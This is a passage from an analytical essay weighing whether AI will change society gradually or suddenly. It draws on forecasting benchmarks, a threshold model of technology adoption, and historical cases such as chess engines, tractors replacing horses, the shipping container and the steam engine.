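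Farrell and Shalizi argue that because no one can keep track of millions of other people, large societies rely on systems that reduce complicated realities to simple summaries. A market compresses information about harvests, wages and shipping into the price of bread. A bureaucracy sorts households into categories so that officials can decide who gets a benefit. Farrell and Shalizi call these summaries "coarse-grainings". A language model, in their account, is a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text, which people can use by asking for things in ordinary language. With their coauthors, they have suggested that language models might be comparable in importance to markets, bureaucracy or even print.

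In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell argues that powerful technologies take a long time to implement because people fight over how society should be reorganized, and for whose benefit. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to decide claims. Models trained to do well on average tend to do worse in rare situations, so claimants in unusual circumstances would have good reason to object. Staff might object too, and the dispute could end up in court. Better technology might settle some of these disputes, but not a dispute about who should have the authority to decide.

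Shalizi argued in 2010 that the Industrial Revolution was the "Singularity", a moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition. Farrell thinks it is still going on, as a "Slow Singularity" of which AI is the latest part. He does not present this view as a compromise between Narayanan and Kapoor's and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and surpasses humans within a few years.

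That is a good reason not to equate "slow" with "calm", but it gives only weak support to a forecast of slow change. A transformation that takes two centuries can include individual changes that take a few years, and Farrell and Shalizi say that the consequences of AI are impossible to predict.

### Whether the thesis can be refuted

The thesis that AI is a normal technology seems hard to disprove if it allows for AI spreading quickly or slowly and doing great harm or very little. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that its core is a causal framework, not a list of predicted effects. In this framework, AI capabilities affect society through a long chain of steps, and benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Anyone who accepts this, they say, accepts the thesis. They grant that many readers will find it "almost tautological" and call it a very weak claim, but they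 think it is still worth stating because people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, see the matter so differently.

This reply supports the framework but not the forecast. The existence of a causal chain between AI research and social change doesn't determine whether the chain takes three years or forty. Narayanan and Kapoor get "decades" from further claims about how quickly firms, professions and legislatures can change, and those claims could be false. If most large companies rebuilt themselves around AI within five years, the forecast would be wrong even though the causal chain was intact.

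They accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system designs a better successor. That concession is sensible, but it is in tension with their argument that self-improvement could not overcome the outside limits.

### Testing the forecasting prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction that others have since been able to test, which is that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. The prediction supports their view that people will be able to stay in control of advanced AI. It has little to do with how fast AI will spread, so its failure would not refute the forecast of slow change.

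Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting. They argue that forecasting has a high "irreducible error", meaning that some of what happens is random and no forecaster can foresee it. For example, a late scandal can decide an election. Chess has no such randomness, so a computer can keep gaining an advantage by calculating further ahead.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that there was no reason evolution would have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that they were not talking about a biological limit. People forecast with polls, training and software, and all of these can improve. They added that advances in AI could improve human forecasting too. This makes the prediction harder to test, because a team that copied an AI's forecasts could never fall far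 behind it. A fair test has to limit the humans to the simple tools that the original prediction mentions.

When the essay came out, professional forecasters were well ahead of the best AI bots. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series comparing a team of its professionals with a team of the best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots lost. The bots scored −17.7 points per question in the first quarter of 2025 and −20.0 in the second. They had reached −1.25 by spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer round (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one more than 90% of the time.

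Individual results are also close. In the same summer round, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. In September 2026, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament open to people and bots (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). An AI had come third in the previous Cup, behind two people.

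The Cup victory is weaker evidence against the prediction than it sounds. Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) that each Cup has only about fifty questions and that luck plays a large part. The winner also beat people competing individually, while Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident in their prediction about teams. But one bot's luck can't explain the overall standings. De Neufville (2026) observes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in late August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

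ForecastBench, a separate test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with "superforecasters", people with a record of exceptional accuracy. In July 2026, the institute announced a likely tie in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The tie may be less informative than it looks. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's questions about prediction markets, found that none of 527 forecasters demonstrably beat the market price they had been shown. On those questions, a bot could do well just by repeating the price.

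Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes that AI has caught up with them. In *Not So Fast*, it reports that language models have not equaled its forecasters in client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also cites Metaculus's finding that professional forecasters led the bots by a large margin in every round. That was true through 2025 but not in 2026.

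The prediction has held so far. The Metaculus team comparison is the closest test of it, and a tie is not meaningful outperformance. But a tie in 2026 could also mean that the bots were in the process of overtaking people. If people are near the limit, the bots should level off at about the professionals' standard. The change between spring and summer was too small to distinguish from chance, so it doesn't show whether they are leveling off.

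The gap between human and AI forecasters may reappear on harder questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander judges that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as whether a party will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how well that success carries over to conditional questions, such as how the party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash.

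## The case that steady progress can have sudden effects

The best AI bots on Metaculus nearly caught up with its professional forecasters in about a year. Steady improvement can produce a change this fast without a breakthrough if the gap between losing badly to the professionals and matching them is small compared with how much the bots improve in a year. Some writers expect the same to happen in much of the economy.

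Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in his December 2025 essay "Horses" that machines can improve steadily but suddenly catch up with the animals or people they compete with. He wrote that engines improved steadily for two centuries, for most of that time without affecting the number of horses, and then 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Computer chess improved by about 50 rating points a year, so a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 could expect to lose 90% of them ten years later. Part of Jones's own job was answering technical questions from new colleagues. Within about six months of Anthropic's model Claude becoming able to answer some of these questions, most of them had stopped coming to him.

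AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Scott Alexander co-wrote, makes a related argument in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. They had predicted that AI would take over AI research gradually, rather than in a single discontinuous moment. Alexander and his coauthors agree, and say "there are no discontinuities in our model". Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth are both continuous. They compare such growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is too steep to ski down safely even though points a millimeter apart are at almost the same height.

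Jones's argument works even if AI never improves faster than it does now. Alexander's depends on progress accelerating.

### The threshold model

Economists have a simple model of how steady improvement can lead to sudden adoption. Each user has an adoption threshold, the quality at which the technology becomes worth adopting for that user. Call user *i*'s threshold *θᵢ* and the technology's quality at time *t* *q(t)*. The user adopts as soon as *q(t)* reaches *θᵢ*, so the share of users who have adopted is

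*A(t) = F(q(t))*

where *F(x)* is the share of users whose thresholds are no higher than *x*. The pace of adoption therefore depends on how much users differ, as well as on how fast the technology improves.

Suppose the thresholds follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation *σ*, and quality rises by *g* points a year. A tenth of users have thresholds more than 1.28 standard deviations below the average, and another tenth have thresholds more than 1.28 above it. To get from 10% adoption to 90%, quality has to rise by 2.56 standard deviations, so

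*years from 10% to 90% adoption = 2.56 × σ / g*

If quality rises by 2 points a year, a spread of 5 points gives about 6 years, and a spread of 25 points gives 32 years. The table shows both cases with a starting quality of 60 and an average threshold of 100.

| Year | Quality | Adoption if *σ* = 5 | Adoption if *σ* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0% | 5% |
| 10 | 80 | 0% | 21% |
| 15 | 90 | 2% | 34% |
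| 20 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 110 | 98% | 66% |
| 30 | 120 | 100% | 79% |

When potential users are alike, the technology would be 50% better in year 15 and still have almost no users, but nearly everyone would have it by year 25. When they differ widely, the same improvement brings them in a few at a time over decades.

Acceleration can make adoption sudden even when users differ. With a spread of 25, quality has to rise by 64 points to take adoption from 10% to 90%. That takes 32 years at a steady 2 points a year, but only about five if the yearly gain starts at 2 points and doubles every year. Alexander and his coauthors can therefore expect sudden effects without a jump in the curve. They expect the acceleration to come mainly from AI doing AI research, so this part of their case depends on that forecast being right.

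The model leaves out the time users need to reorganize once a technology is worth having, a delay that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize. Adding this delay doesn't necessarily make the change gradual. If every user took ten years to reorganize, adoption would start ten years later but spread just as quickly. Adoption slows down if the delays vary widely. In the example with similar users, suppose the delays also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of six years, and are unrelated to the thresholds. Going from 10% to 90% adoption would then take about 17 years rather than 6. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore implies gradual change, rather than just later change, only if organizations differ a lot in how long they take to adapt.

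### Chess

Jones's chess example overstates the speed of the change. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score:

*expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))*

Here *D* is the opponent's rating minus the player's, and a draw counts as half a win. A player with an expected score of 10% is rated about 382 points below the opponent, and one with 90% is rated about 382 points above. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 763 points, or about 15 years at 50 points a year. In ten years at that rate, a computer would gain 500 points, enough to raise its expected score from 19% to 81%.

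The rate of 50 points a year is about right. The top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list was 1631 in 1984, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts it at 3558 by July 2020. That is an average gain of 54 points a year.

Jones's starting date is harder to defend, since Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov in 1997. But Deep Blue was a supercomputer that won one close match, and the best program on the Swedish list didn't pass the top human rating until 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 and Kasparov was at 2851. Counting back at 50 points a year, the best program would have been rated about 2600 in 2000, with an expected score of 19% against Kasparov and 64% against a grandmaster rated 2500. So Jones's description roughly fits the best player in the world in 2000, but many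 other grandmasters were already weaker than the best program.

Chess players have different ratings, so computers caught up with them at different times. Any one player went from usually beating computers to usually losing to them over about 15 years, but the change took much longer for chess players as a group. By 1957, a program was playing at the level of a human beginner, around 800 points, and AI Impacts estimates that it took about 49 more years to reach superhuman play. Jones describes what happens to an individual, but the effect on a whole profession depends on how widely its members' skills vary.

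The speed of progress has varied in other fields. Computers took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman at Go and about 20 to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, according to AI Impacts. In image classification, they took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, concluded from the board games that general AI would probably also take some time to go from the skill needed for a minimum-wage job to that of an AI researcher. She pointed out that combining many skills that each improve gradually, at different times, wouldn't obviously make the overall change faster.

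Grace also gave a reason that general AI might pass through the human range faster than chess programs did. Doubling a chess program's computing power added only 30 to 60 rating points. From the weak correlation between people's brain size and intelligence, she very roughly estimated that doubling the size of a brain would add about 300 points. If AI's abilities increased with computing power more like people's seem to increase with brain size, AI could pass through the range several times faster. She called this an open question, and the estimate depends on too many guesses to be given much weight.

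### Horses and tractors

The first half of Jones's claim about horses holds up. Engines improved throughout the period from 1840 to 1920, yet the number of horses and mules on American farms rose from 4.3 million to 25.2 million, according to the table *Horses and Mules* in the US Bureau of the Census's 1959 Census of Agriculture.

The number of farm horses and mules fell more slowly than he says. It dropped by 60% between 1930 and 1950, not 90%, and a fall of nearly 90% took from 1920 to 1959. The table below combines the census counts with tractor figures from Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001). The last row uses 1959 data for the animals and the share of farms, and 1960 data for horsepower.

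| Year | Farm horses and mules | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 47% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 3.0 million | 72% | 97% |

The decline got steeper in percentage terms, from 25% in the 1920s to 61% between 1950 and 1959. But the number of animals lost each decade was fairly even, between 4.7 and 6.3 million, so on this measure the decline looks gradual.

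Counts of animals can also be misleading because farmers kept horses that hardly worked. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, found that about two-thirds of the farms still using work animals in 1956 used them for less than ten days that year. Horsepower is a better measure of the shift from animals to tractors, but tractors' share of it still took about 30 years to rise from 11% to 88%. The share of farms with a tractor rose even more slowly. With the threshold model fitted to the shares for 1920 and 1959, the rise from 10% of farms to 90% would take about 42 years.

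Jones could have used the example of horses that didn't live on farms. Olmstead and Rhode cite an estimate that the number of these horses fell 82%, from 2.13 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925. Many of them worked in cities and mines. Their owners were probably more alike than farmers were, because hauling loads through streets is a narrower job than running a farm, though we can't establish this from the estimate alone.

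When farms adopted tractors depended partly on what they grew. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 study that found tractors could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% of those for row crops such as corn. They sat too low to drive through a field of growing corn without damaging it. A corn farmer with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the jobs it couldn't do, and five or six horses could run the whole farm without a tractor, so buying one saved almost nothing. Tractors spread through the wheat states in the 1920s, and through the corn states in the 1930s after International Harvester had introduced the Farmall, which could work among row crops.

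Farms also differed in size and in what they paid for labor. In 1940, 45% of farms in the northern plains and neighboring states had a tractor, compared with under 4% in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi. Csorba explained that Southern labor was relatively cheap and that a farmer with only a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually couldn't afford a tractor and its equipment without also doing paid work for others.

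Once farmers were buying tractors, improvements that nearly all of them wanted spread much faster. Allis-Chalmers put rubber tires on its new models in 1932, and within six years 95% of new American tractors had them. These farmers had already decided to buy a tractor, so they probably had similar thresholds for adopting better tires.

#### Why tractors took so long

Historians have often attributed the slow spread of tractors to obstacles such as a lack of credit. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri tested whether such obstacles were needed to explain it. They built a model in which farmers could rent any equipment and always chose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and labor. When they gave it the actual prices, wages and tractor quality from 1910 to 1960, it closely reproduced the spread of tractors.

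Their explanation has two parts. The quality of tractors improved gradually, more than doubling between 1920 and 1955. Farming with horses also took more labor, but labor was cheap for a long time. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, fell by half by 1934 and then doubled in the 1940s. Manuelli and Seshadri consider wages the more important cause. With wages fixed at their 1910 level, their model predicts about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s. But with quality fixed at its 1910 level, the model also predicts far fewer tractors than there actually were, so neither cause is enough alone.

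This complicates Jones's story. In the threshold model, higher wages lower the threshold, because even a mediocre tractor is worth buying when it costs more to hire people to drive horses. Some of the horses' decline in the 1940s therefore came from rising wages and would have happened even if tractors had stopped improving. Wages could similarly speed or slow the adoption of AI. A shortage of nurses would make hospitals more willing to use imperfect AI, while falling wages for office workers would make AI less attractive to employers.

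Manuelli and Seshadri's model also weakens the tractor as evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. If farmers waited because tractors weren't yet good enough or labor wasn't yet expensive enough, their slowness doesn't tell us how long organizations would take to adopt a technology that was clearly better. The model can't rule out obstacles to adoption, because a model can match the data for the wrong reasons, but it makes them less necessary to explain the delay.

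Olmstead and Rhode are skeptical of calculating fixed thresholds for tractors at all. One reason is that farmers changed their farms to suit the machine. In a 1916 survey in Illinois, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had increased the land they farmed, by an average of about 120 acres. Another is that farmers could keep horses or mules alongside a tractor, as about four-fifths of the farms with tractors did in 1940. A business can similarly use AI for part of a job and keep its staff for the rest, or take on more work because AI has made it cheaper. Both responses make the switch from the old way of working less abrupt.

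### How alike AI's users are

Tractors spread more slowly than most inventions, measured by the share of farms that had one. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. But steam locomotives took 54 years, and hybrid corn took between 4 and 12. How quickly AI spreads depends partly on whether its users are more alike than those of earlier technologies.

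Factories differed in how easily they could adopt electricity and how much they gained from it, but such differences matter less for AI. A new factory could plan its layout around electric motors, while an old one had to tear out shafts and belts, and a mill with cheap water power had less to gain. Almost anyone with an internet connection can use a language model at much the same price, and trying one requires no building work. The same model can also write code, draft contracts and answer customers, so one improvement can help many kinds of users at once.

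Users of AI differ greatly in how much error they can accept. A marketing team can throw away one draft in five, but a pharmacy can't accept that error rate in prescriptions. How easily people can check the output also matters. A programmer can run a test in seconds, but a manager may not learn for months that a strategy was bad.

Some of these differences are now measurable. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. An output counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. The researchers wanted to know whether AI progress comes in "crashing waves", which take models from almost always failing at some tasks to almost always succeeding, or as a "rising tide", which raises success rates on all tasks together.

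Mertens and colleagues looked at how AI's success rate changes with the time a task takes a person. If longer tasks are much harder for AI, each new model suddenly masters tasks that its predecessor couldn't do. An earlier study of software and research tasks by the AI evaluation group METR had found this pattern, with the odds of success falling by about two-thirds when a task was ten times longer. Mertens and colleagues found that the odds fell by only about a quarter. They concluded that progress is a rising tide, and that AI is unlikely to go from performing poorly to outperforming workers on a set of tasks within a single year.

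AI is improving quickly, though. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, its success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the odds of success keep improving at this pace, the success rate on any given task will take about 12 years to rise from 10% to 90%, a little less than the 15 years it took computers to overtake an individual chess player.

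The threshold model's predictions, however, depend on how far apart in time different users get the success rate they need. On this point, the same data are less reassuring than Mertens and colleagues suggest. Because longer tasks are only slightly harder, AI reaches any given success rate on ten-hour tasks only about nine months after it does on one-hour tasks. The gap between fields of work is also small, at about two years at the current pace. Counting only tasks that involve text, success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. If most employers needed roughly the same reliability, AI could become good enough for a very wide range of text-based work within a few years, even though it had improved gradually on every task.

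Users differ in how much reliability they need, and this spreads adoption out much more. Someone satisfied with 80% success could start using AI for a task about nine years before someone who needs 99%. This calculation extends the trend well beyond the data, and Mertens and colleagues warn that such projections are least certain near 100%. Still, it suggests that the sharpest change will come in work where people can tolerate or easily correct mistakes, and that adoption will be slower and more drawn out in work where they can't.

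The study probably makes users look more alike than they are. Each task came with all the information it required, whereas in a real company some of it may be in an old database or known only to a colleague. Companies also differ in the cost of connecting AI to their systems and in the rules they have to follow. A firm whose tasks depend on one another may have to wait until AI can do the hardest one.

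Alexander and his coauthors think Narayanan and Kapoor look at the wrong users. Hospitals are slow to adopt tools for predicting sepsis because they have to buy them, connect them to their records and train the staff. Meanwhile, doctors have started using ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals. Alexander and his coauthors cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used it to help with clinical decisions, and conclude that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, will set the pace of adoption.

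Adoption can start with individual users, because a doctor who wants a second opinion has a much lower threshold for using AI than a hospital replacing its procedures. But low thresholds for some users don't make the rest of the adoption curve steep. If a doctor checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT, the hospital may still have the same staff, waiting list and legal responsibilities.

The argument is stronger when a few early users can affect everyone else. Alexander and his coauthors focus mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model the day training ends, with few regulations to delay it. If these organizations matter most, the average user's threshold is largely irrelevant, and forecasts based on the whole economy could miss the change until it was well under way.

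### People can change jobs

Even if AI matches people's abilities suddenly, workers would not necessarily end up like the horses that tractors replaced. Tractors also replaced farm workers, and White describes in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* how manufacturing and services absorbed millions of them. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving American farms the work of at least 1.7 million people. Horses had no such alternatives, and in 1956 nearly half of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms were slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

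In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects to the analogy between workers and horses. In a passage quoted in *AI and the future of labor demand* (2026), he explains that demand for human labor would fall to zero only if no spending went to a person at any point in the supply chain, not even to someone who cleans the building where a product is made. That is very unlikely any time soon. But the analogy doesn't require demand to fall to zero, because demand for horses didn't either. The United States still had 5.3 million horses in 1999, almost all for recreation. Workers could be much worse off long before demand for their labor reached zero.

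Economists often add an argument from comparative advantage, the idea that people can gain from trade even with someone who is better than they are at everything. If computing power is limited, it makes sense to use AI where its advantage is greatest and leave other work to people. The essay *Why I'm worried about job loss* replies that the argument doesn't show how many jobs will remain, what they will pay or who will receive the gains. People might keep a comparative advantage in only a few tasks, at a fraction of their current wages.

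Unlike horses, people can also own the machines that replace them. Someone with enough shares in companies that profit from AI could lose a salary and still be better off. But ownership protects people in proportion to what they own, and a worker who depends entirely on wages has little protection unless governments redistribute some of the gains.

Retirement can absorb much less of a fast decline in jobs than of a slow one. The number of American farm workers fell by about half over the 50 years from 1910 to 1960, from 11.7 million to 6.0 million. If AI's adoption thresholds are close enough together for a similar decline to take six years, most of the people affected will still be in mid-career.

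## What technologies built from old parts have done

Tractors changed farming gradually, as manufacturers improved one machine for a fairly fixed set of jobs. Other technologies, such as the shipping container and the steam engine, had their largest effects after someone combined existing parts in a new way or put an existing device to a new use. Both mattered a great deal, which weakens the argument that AI can't change much because language models contain no fundamentally new idea.

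### Combining, rearranging and moving old parts

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. A hundred ideas make 4,950 possible pairs. If one pair in a hundred proves useful, that adds about 50 ideas, and 150 ideas make 11,175 pairs. Soon there are more pairs than anyone can try. Weitzman concluded that the work of turning potential ideas into usable ones limits growth more than a shortage of new ideas does.

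On this account, almost every invention has old parts. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. Trivial inventions have old parts too, so we can't tell which inventions will be important from the age of their parts.

Experts can miss an important change in a technology when its parts are familiar. In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), the management scholars Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark distinguished changes to a product's components from changes to how the components fit together. They studied makers of aligners, machines used to print circuit patterns on silicon chips. One leading firm, Kasper, made aligners that pressed the pattern against the silicon. When Canon introduced one that left a tiny gap, Kasper's engineers examined it and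 judged it a copy of their own machine. The parts were much the same, but Canon had changed how they worked together to keep the gap accurate, and Kasper lost its lead. This case is about competition between firms, so it isn't direct evidence of effects on society.

Daniel Levinthal, another management scholar, argued in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (1998) that the critical event is usually an existing technology's move into a new use, not a transformation of the technology itself. He compared this to speciation, in which a population that settles somewhere new comes under different pressures and becomes a new species. A new market can likewise reward different qualities and bring in more money, and the technology that develops there may return to displace older ones.

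His example is wireless communication. According to a chronology in Maclaurin's *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry*, Heinrich Hertz sent and detected wireless signals in his laboratory in 1887. He was testing a theory of electromagnetism, so he only needed waves he could measure across a room. Guglielmo Marconi added a telegraph key and an aerial to similar equipment, and in 1896 he received a message over two miles. Ships, which telegraph wires couldn't reach, became important customers and wanted equipment with a longer range.

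Sending speech by radio required a continuous wave, which Marconi's sparks could not produce. In 1907, Lee de Forest invented the triode, a vacuum tube that could amplify weak signals. AT&T improved it for long-distance telephone lines, then sent speech by wireless from Virginia to the Eiffel Tower in 1915. Wireless companies had considered it a defect that anyone could listen in, but broadcasters built a business on it. Regular programs began in 1920, and by the 1930 census about 40% of American households had a radio. Mobile phones later combined radio with telephone exchanges and computers. The computers passed each call between small local transmitters, so many people in a city could share the same frequencies.

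Broadcasting fits Levinthal's argument well, because its effect on the public came from a new use of equipment developed for private messages. The triode fits less well, because it was a new device and broadcasting would have been much harder without it.

A new use can also spread abruptly when people benefit from choosing the same technology as others. *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion* describes an old and a new technology that both improve in small steps and become more useful as more people adopt them. Because people who switch alone would lose the benefits of using the same technology as others, they may stay with the old one after the new one has overtaken it, and then switch suddenly.

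### The shipping container

The first container voyage used almost no new technology. Railway companies in the United States, Britain and France had experimented with sealed boxes before the Second World War. On April 26, 1956, Malcom McLean, who ran a trucking company, sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on the *Ideal-X*, a converted wartime tanker, using cranes built for other work. McLean's new idea was a single transport system in which trucks, trains and ships would carry the same box from the factory to the customer without anyone repacking it.

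That plan required new equipment and new ports. Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015), in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, report that the first purpose-built container crane, in 1959, moved 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times the average for a gang of dockworkers. This mattered because most shipping costs were incurred on land. Before containers, ports accounted for about 49% of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France, and the ocean voyage for only 24%.

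Between 1965 and 1970–71, the cargo handled per hour of dock labor in Britain and Europe rose from 1.7 tons to 30. The journey between Europe and Australia fell from 70 days to 34, and the cost of insurance on that route fell by five-sixths, partly because dockworkers could no longer steal from the cargo. Ships on the route used to load at any of 11 European ports, but by 1972 they used three.

For ten years after McLean's voyage, containers were largely an American business. International standards for their size and strength came in 1964 and 1965, and regular transatlantic services began in 1966. In Britain, the share of suitable trade carried in containers rose from 20% in 1967 to about 80% in 1973. A container is of little use if the port at the other end can't handle it, so their adoption was the kind of collective switch the punctuated-equilibrium model describes.

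Experts didn't foresee the consequences of container shipping. The Harvard economist Benjamin Chinitz studied freight in New York in the late 1950s and predicted that containers would help the city's factories and wouldn't affect its clothing industry. He didn't consider that cheap transport might let factories on other continents take customers from those in New York. Many researchers in the 1960s assumed that existing trade would continue and gradually move into containers.

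#### How much trade containers created

Bernhofen and his coauthors tried to measure the effect on trade between 1962 and 1990. They recorded when each of 157 countries first handled containers at a port or railway terminal, and which products German engineers had classified in 1968 as suitable for containers. In simplified form, they estimated

*growth in trade = a × (both countries adopt containers) + b × (both adopt and the product fits in a container) + controls*

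The controls include trade agreements and anything that affected all of a country's trade, or all trade in a product, in a given period. The first term compares pairs of countries that adopted containers at different times. Among 22 industrialized countries, it implies that trade 15 years after adoption was about 13 times what it would otherwise have been. A free-trade agreement raised trade by 68% over the same period.

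The estimate of 13 times is hard to take at face value, since total world trade grew only about sevenfold between the early 1960s and 1990. Both figures can be right, because the estimate gives a tiny flow of one product between two countries the same weight as a huge one. A more serious problem is that countries may have built container ports because their trade was already growing. In the full sample of 157 countries, trade was growing faster before adoption. The industrialized countries didn't show this pattern in the main analysis, but that result didn't hold in every check, and Bernhofen and colleagues advise caution.

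The second term compares products within the same pair of countries, so a general boom in trade between them can't explain the result. Trade in products that fit in containers grew about 17% more over the first five years than trade in products that didn't, with no sign of a difference beforehand. This estimate is more believable, but it leaves out benefits that containers brought to all goods, such as better railway links.

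Other economists have found smaller effects from transport. One study estimated that tariff cuts contributed more than three times as much as cheaper transport to the growth in rich countries' trade, and another found that ocean freight rates rose from 1974 to 1984, as oil became expensive. But freight rates between ports don't include most of the savings in time, handling and theft. The container's effect on total trade remains uncertain, but it greatly changed docks within a few years.

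### The steam engine

The steam engine also began with borrowed parts. In the 1690s Denis Papin showed that steam condensing in a cylinder could pull down a piston. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) traces how later engineers divided the functions of Papin's single vessel among separate parts. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 had a separate boiler, based on brewers' boilers, and craftsmen could make its cylinder with skills learned from casting cannons. James Watt added a separate condenser, which he patented in 1769, and later borrowed a device from windmills to regulate his engine's speed.

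Not every step was incremental. Watt first tried small changes to Newcomen's engine, but he found that it had to cool its cylinder to get full power and keep it hot to save coal, and no adjustment could do both. He solved the problem by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which let the cylinder stay hot.

Engineers measured an engine's efficiency by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could lift one foot per bushel of coal. Dividing 170 by the duty in millions gives roughly the pounds of coal burned per horsepower-hour.

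| Engine | Duty (millions) | Coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines, average in 1769 | 5.6 | 30 lb |
| Newcomen engine improved by John Smeaton, 1772 | 9.5 | 18 lb |
| Watt's early pumping engine | 18 | 9 lb |
| Watt's established design | 26 | 6.5 lb |
| Cornish engines, as reported by 1838 | over 52 | under 3.3 lb |

Engines in daily use did somewhat worse than the best designs. *The Cornish Pumping Engine* gives an average of 19.6 million for 17 Watt engines working in Cornwall in 1793.

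In 1838 G. H. Palmer complained that Cornish engineers were reporting more than double the duty of the best Watt engine, which he thought exceeded the limits set by nature. The table's figure for Cornish engines, 52 million, is based on his complaint and is double the 26 million of Watt's established design. The engineers had got these results by using steam at higher pressure and letting it expand in the cylinder, though the accepted theory of heat couldn't explain them.

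Cornish engineers improved their steam engines largely through trial and error. Coal was expensive in Cornwall because it came by sea, so from 1811 mine owners paid for a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, that listed each engine's design and how much work it did per bushel of coal. Nuvolari argues in *Data for engineering design* that these reports let engineers build on one another's small improvements. Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4% before 1813 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852, although its engines were then among the best in the world.

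#### Steam's late effect on growth

Steam engines' coal consumption had fallen by nearly 80% by the time Watt's design was established, yet steam had little effect on the British economy for decades afterward. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimated steam's contribution in two parts: the extra steam power available to each worker, weighted by steam engine owners' share of national income, and the saving as steam power became cheaper.

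Steam power per worker from stationary engines grew 3.9% a year between 1870 and 1910. Multiplying that by steam's 2.2% share of income gives a contribution to growth of about 0.09 percentage points a year. The inflation-adjusted annual cost of a horsepower also fell by £3.90, which saved about £38 million, or 1.84% of GDP, across 9.66 million horsepower. Spread over 40 years, that saving adds another 0.05 points a year, for a total of 0.14. Crafts made similar estimates for railways.

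| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total contribution to labor productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 points a year |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam's contribution rose tenfold after 1830, and railways accounted for four-fifths of the total over the next two decades. This supports Levinthal's argument, since railways were a new use for an engine that had pumped mines and driven mills. Britain's first major line opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s the country had about 7,000 miles of track.

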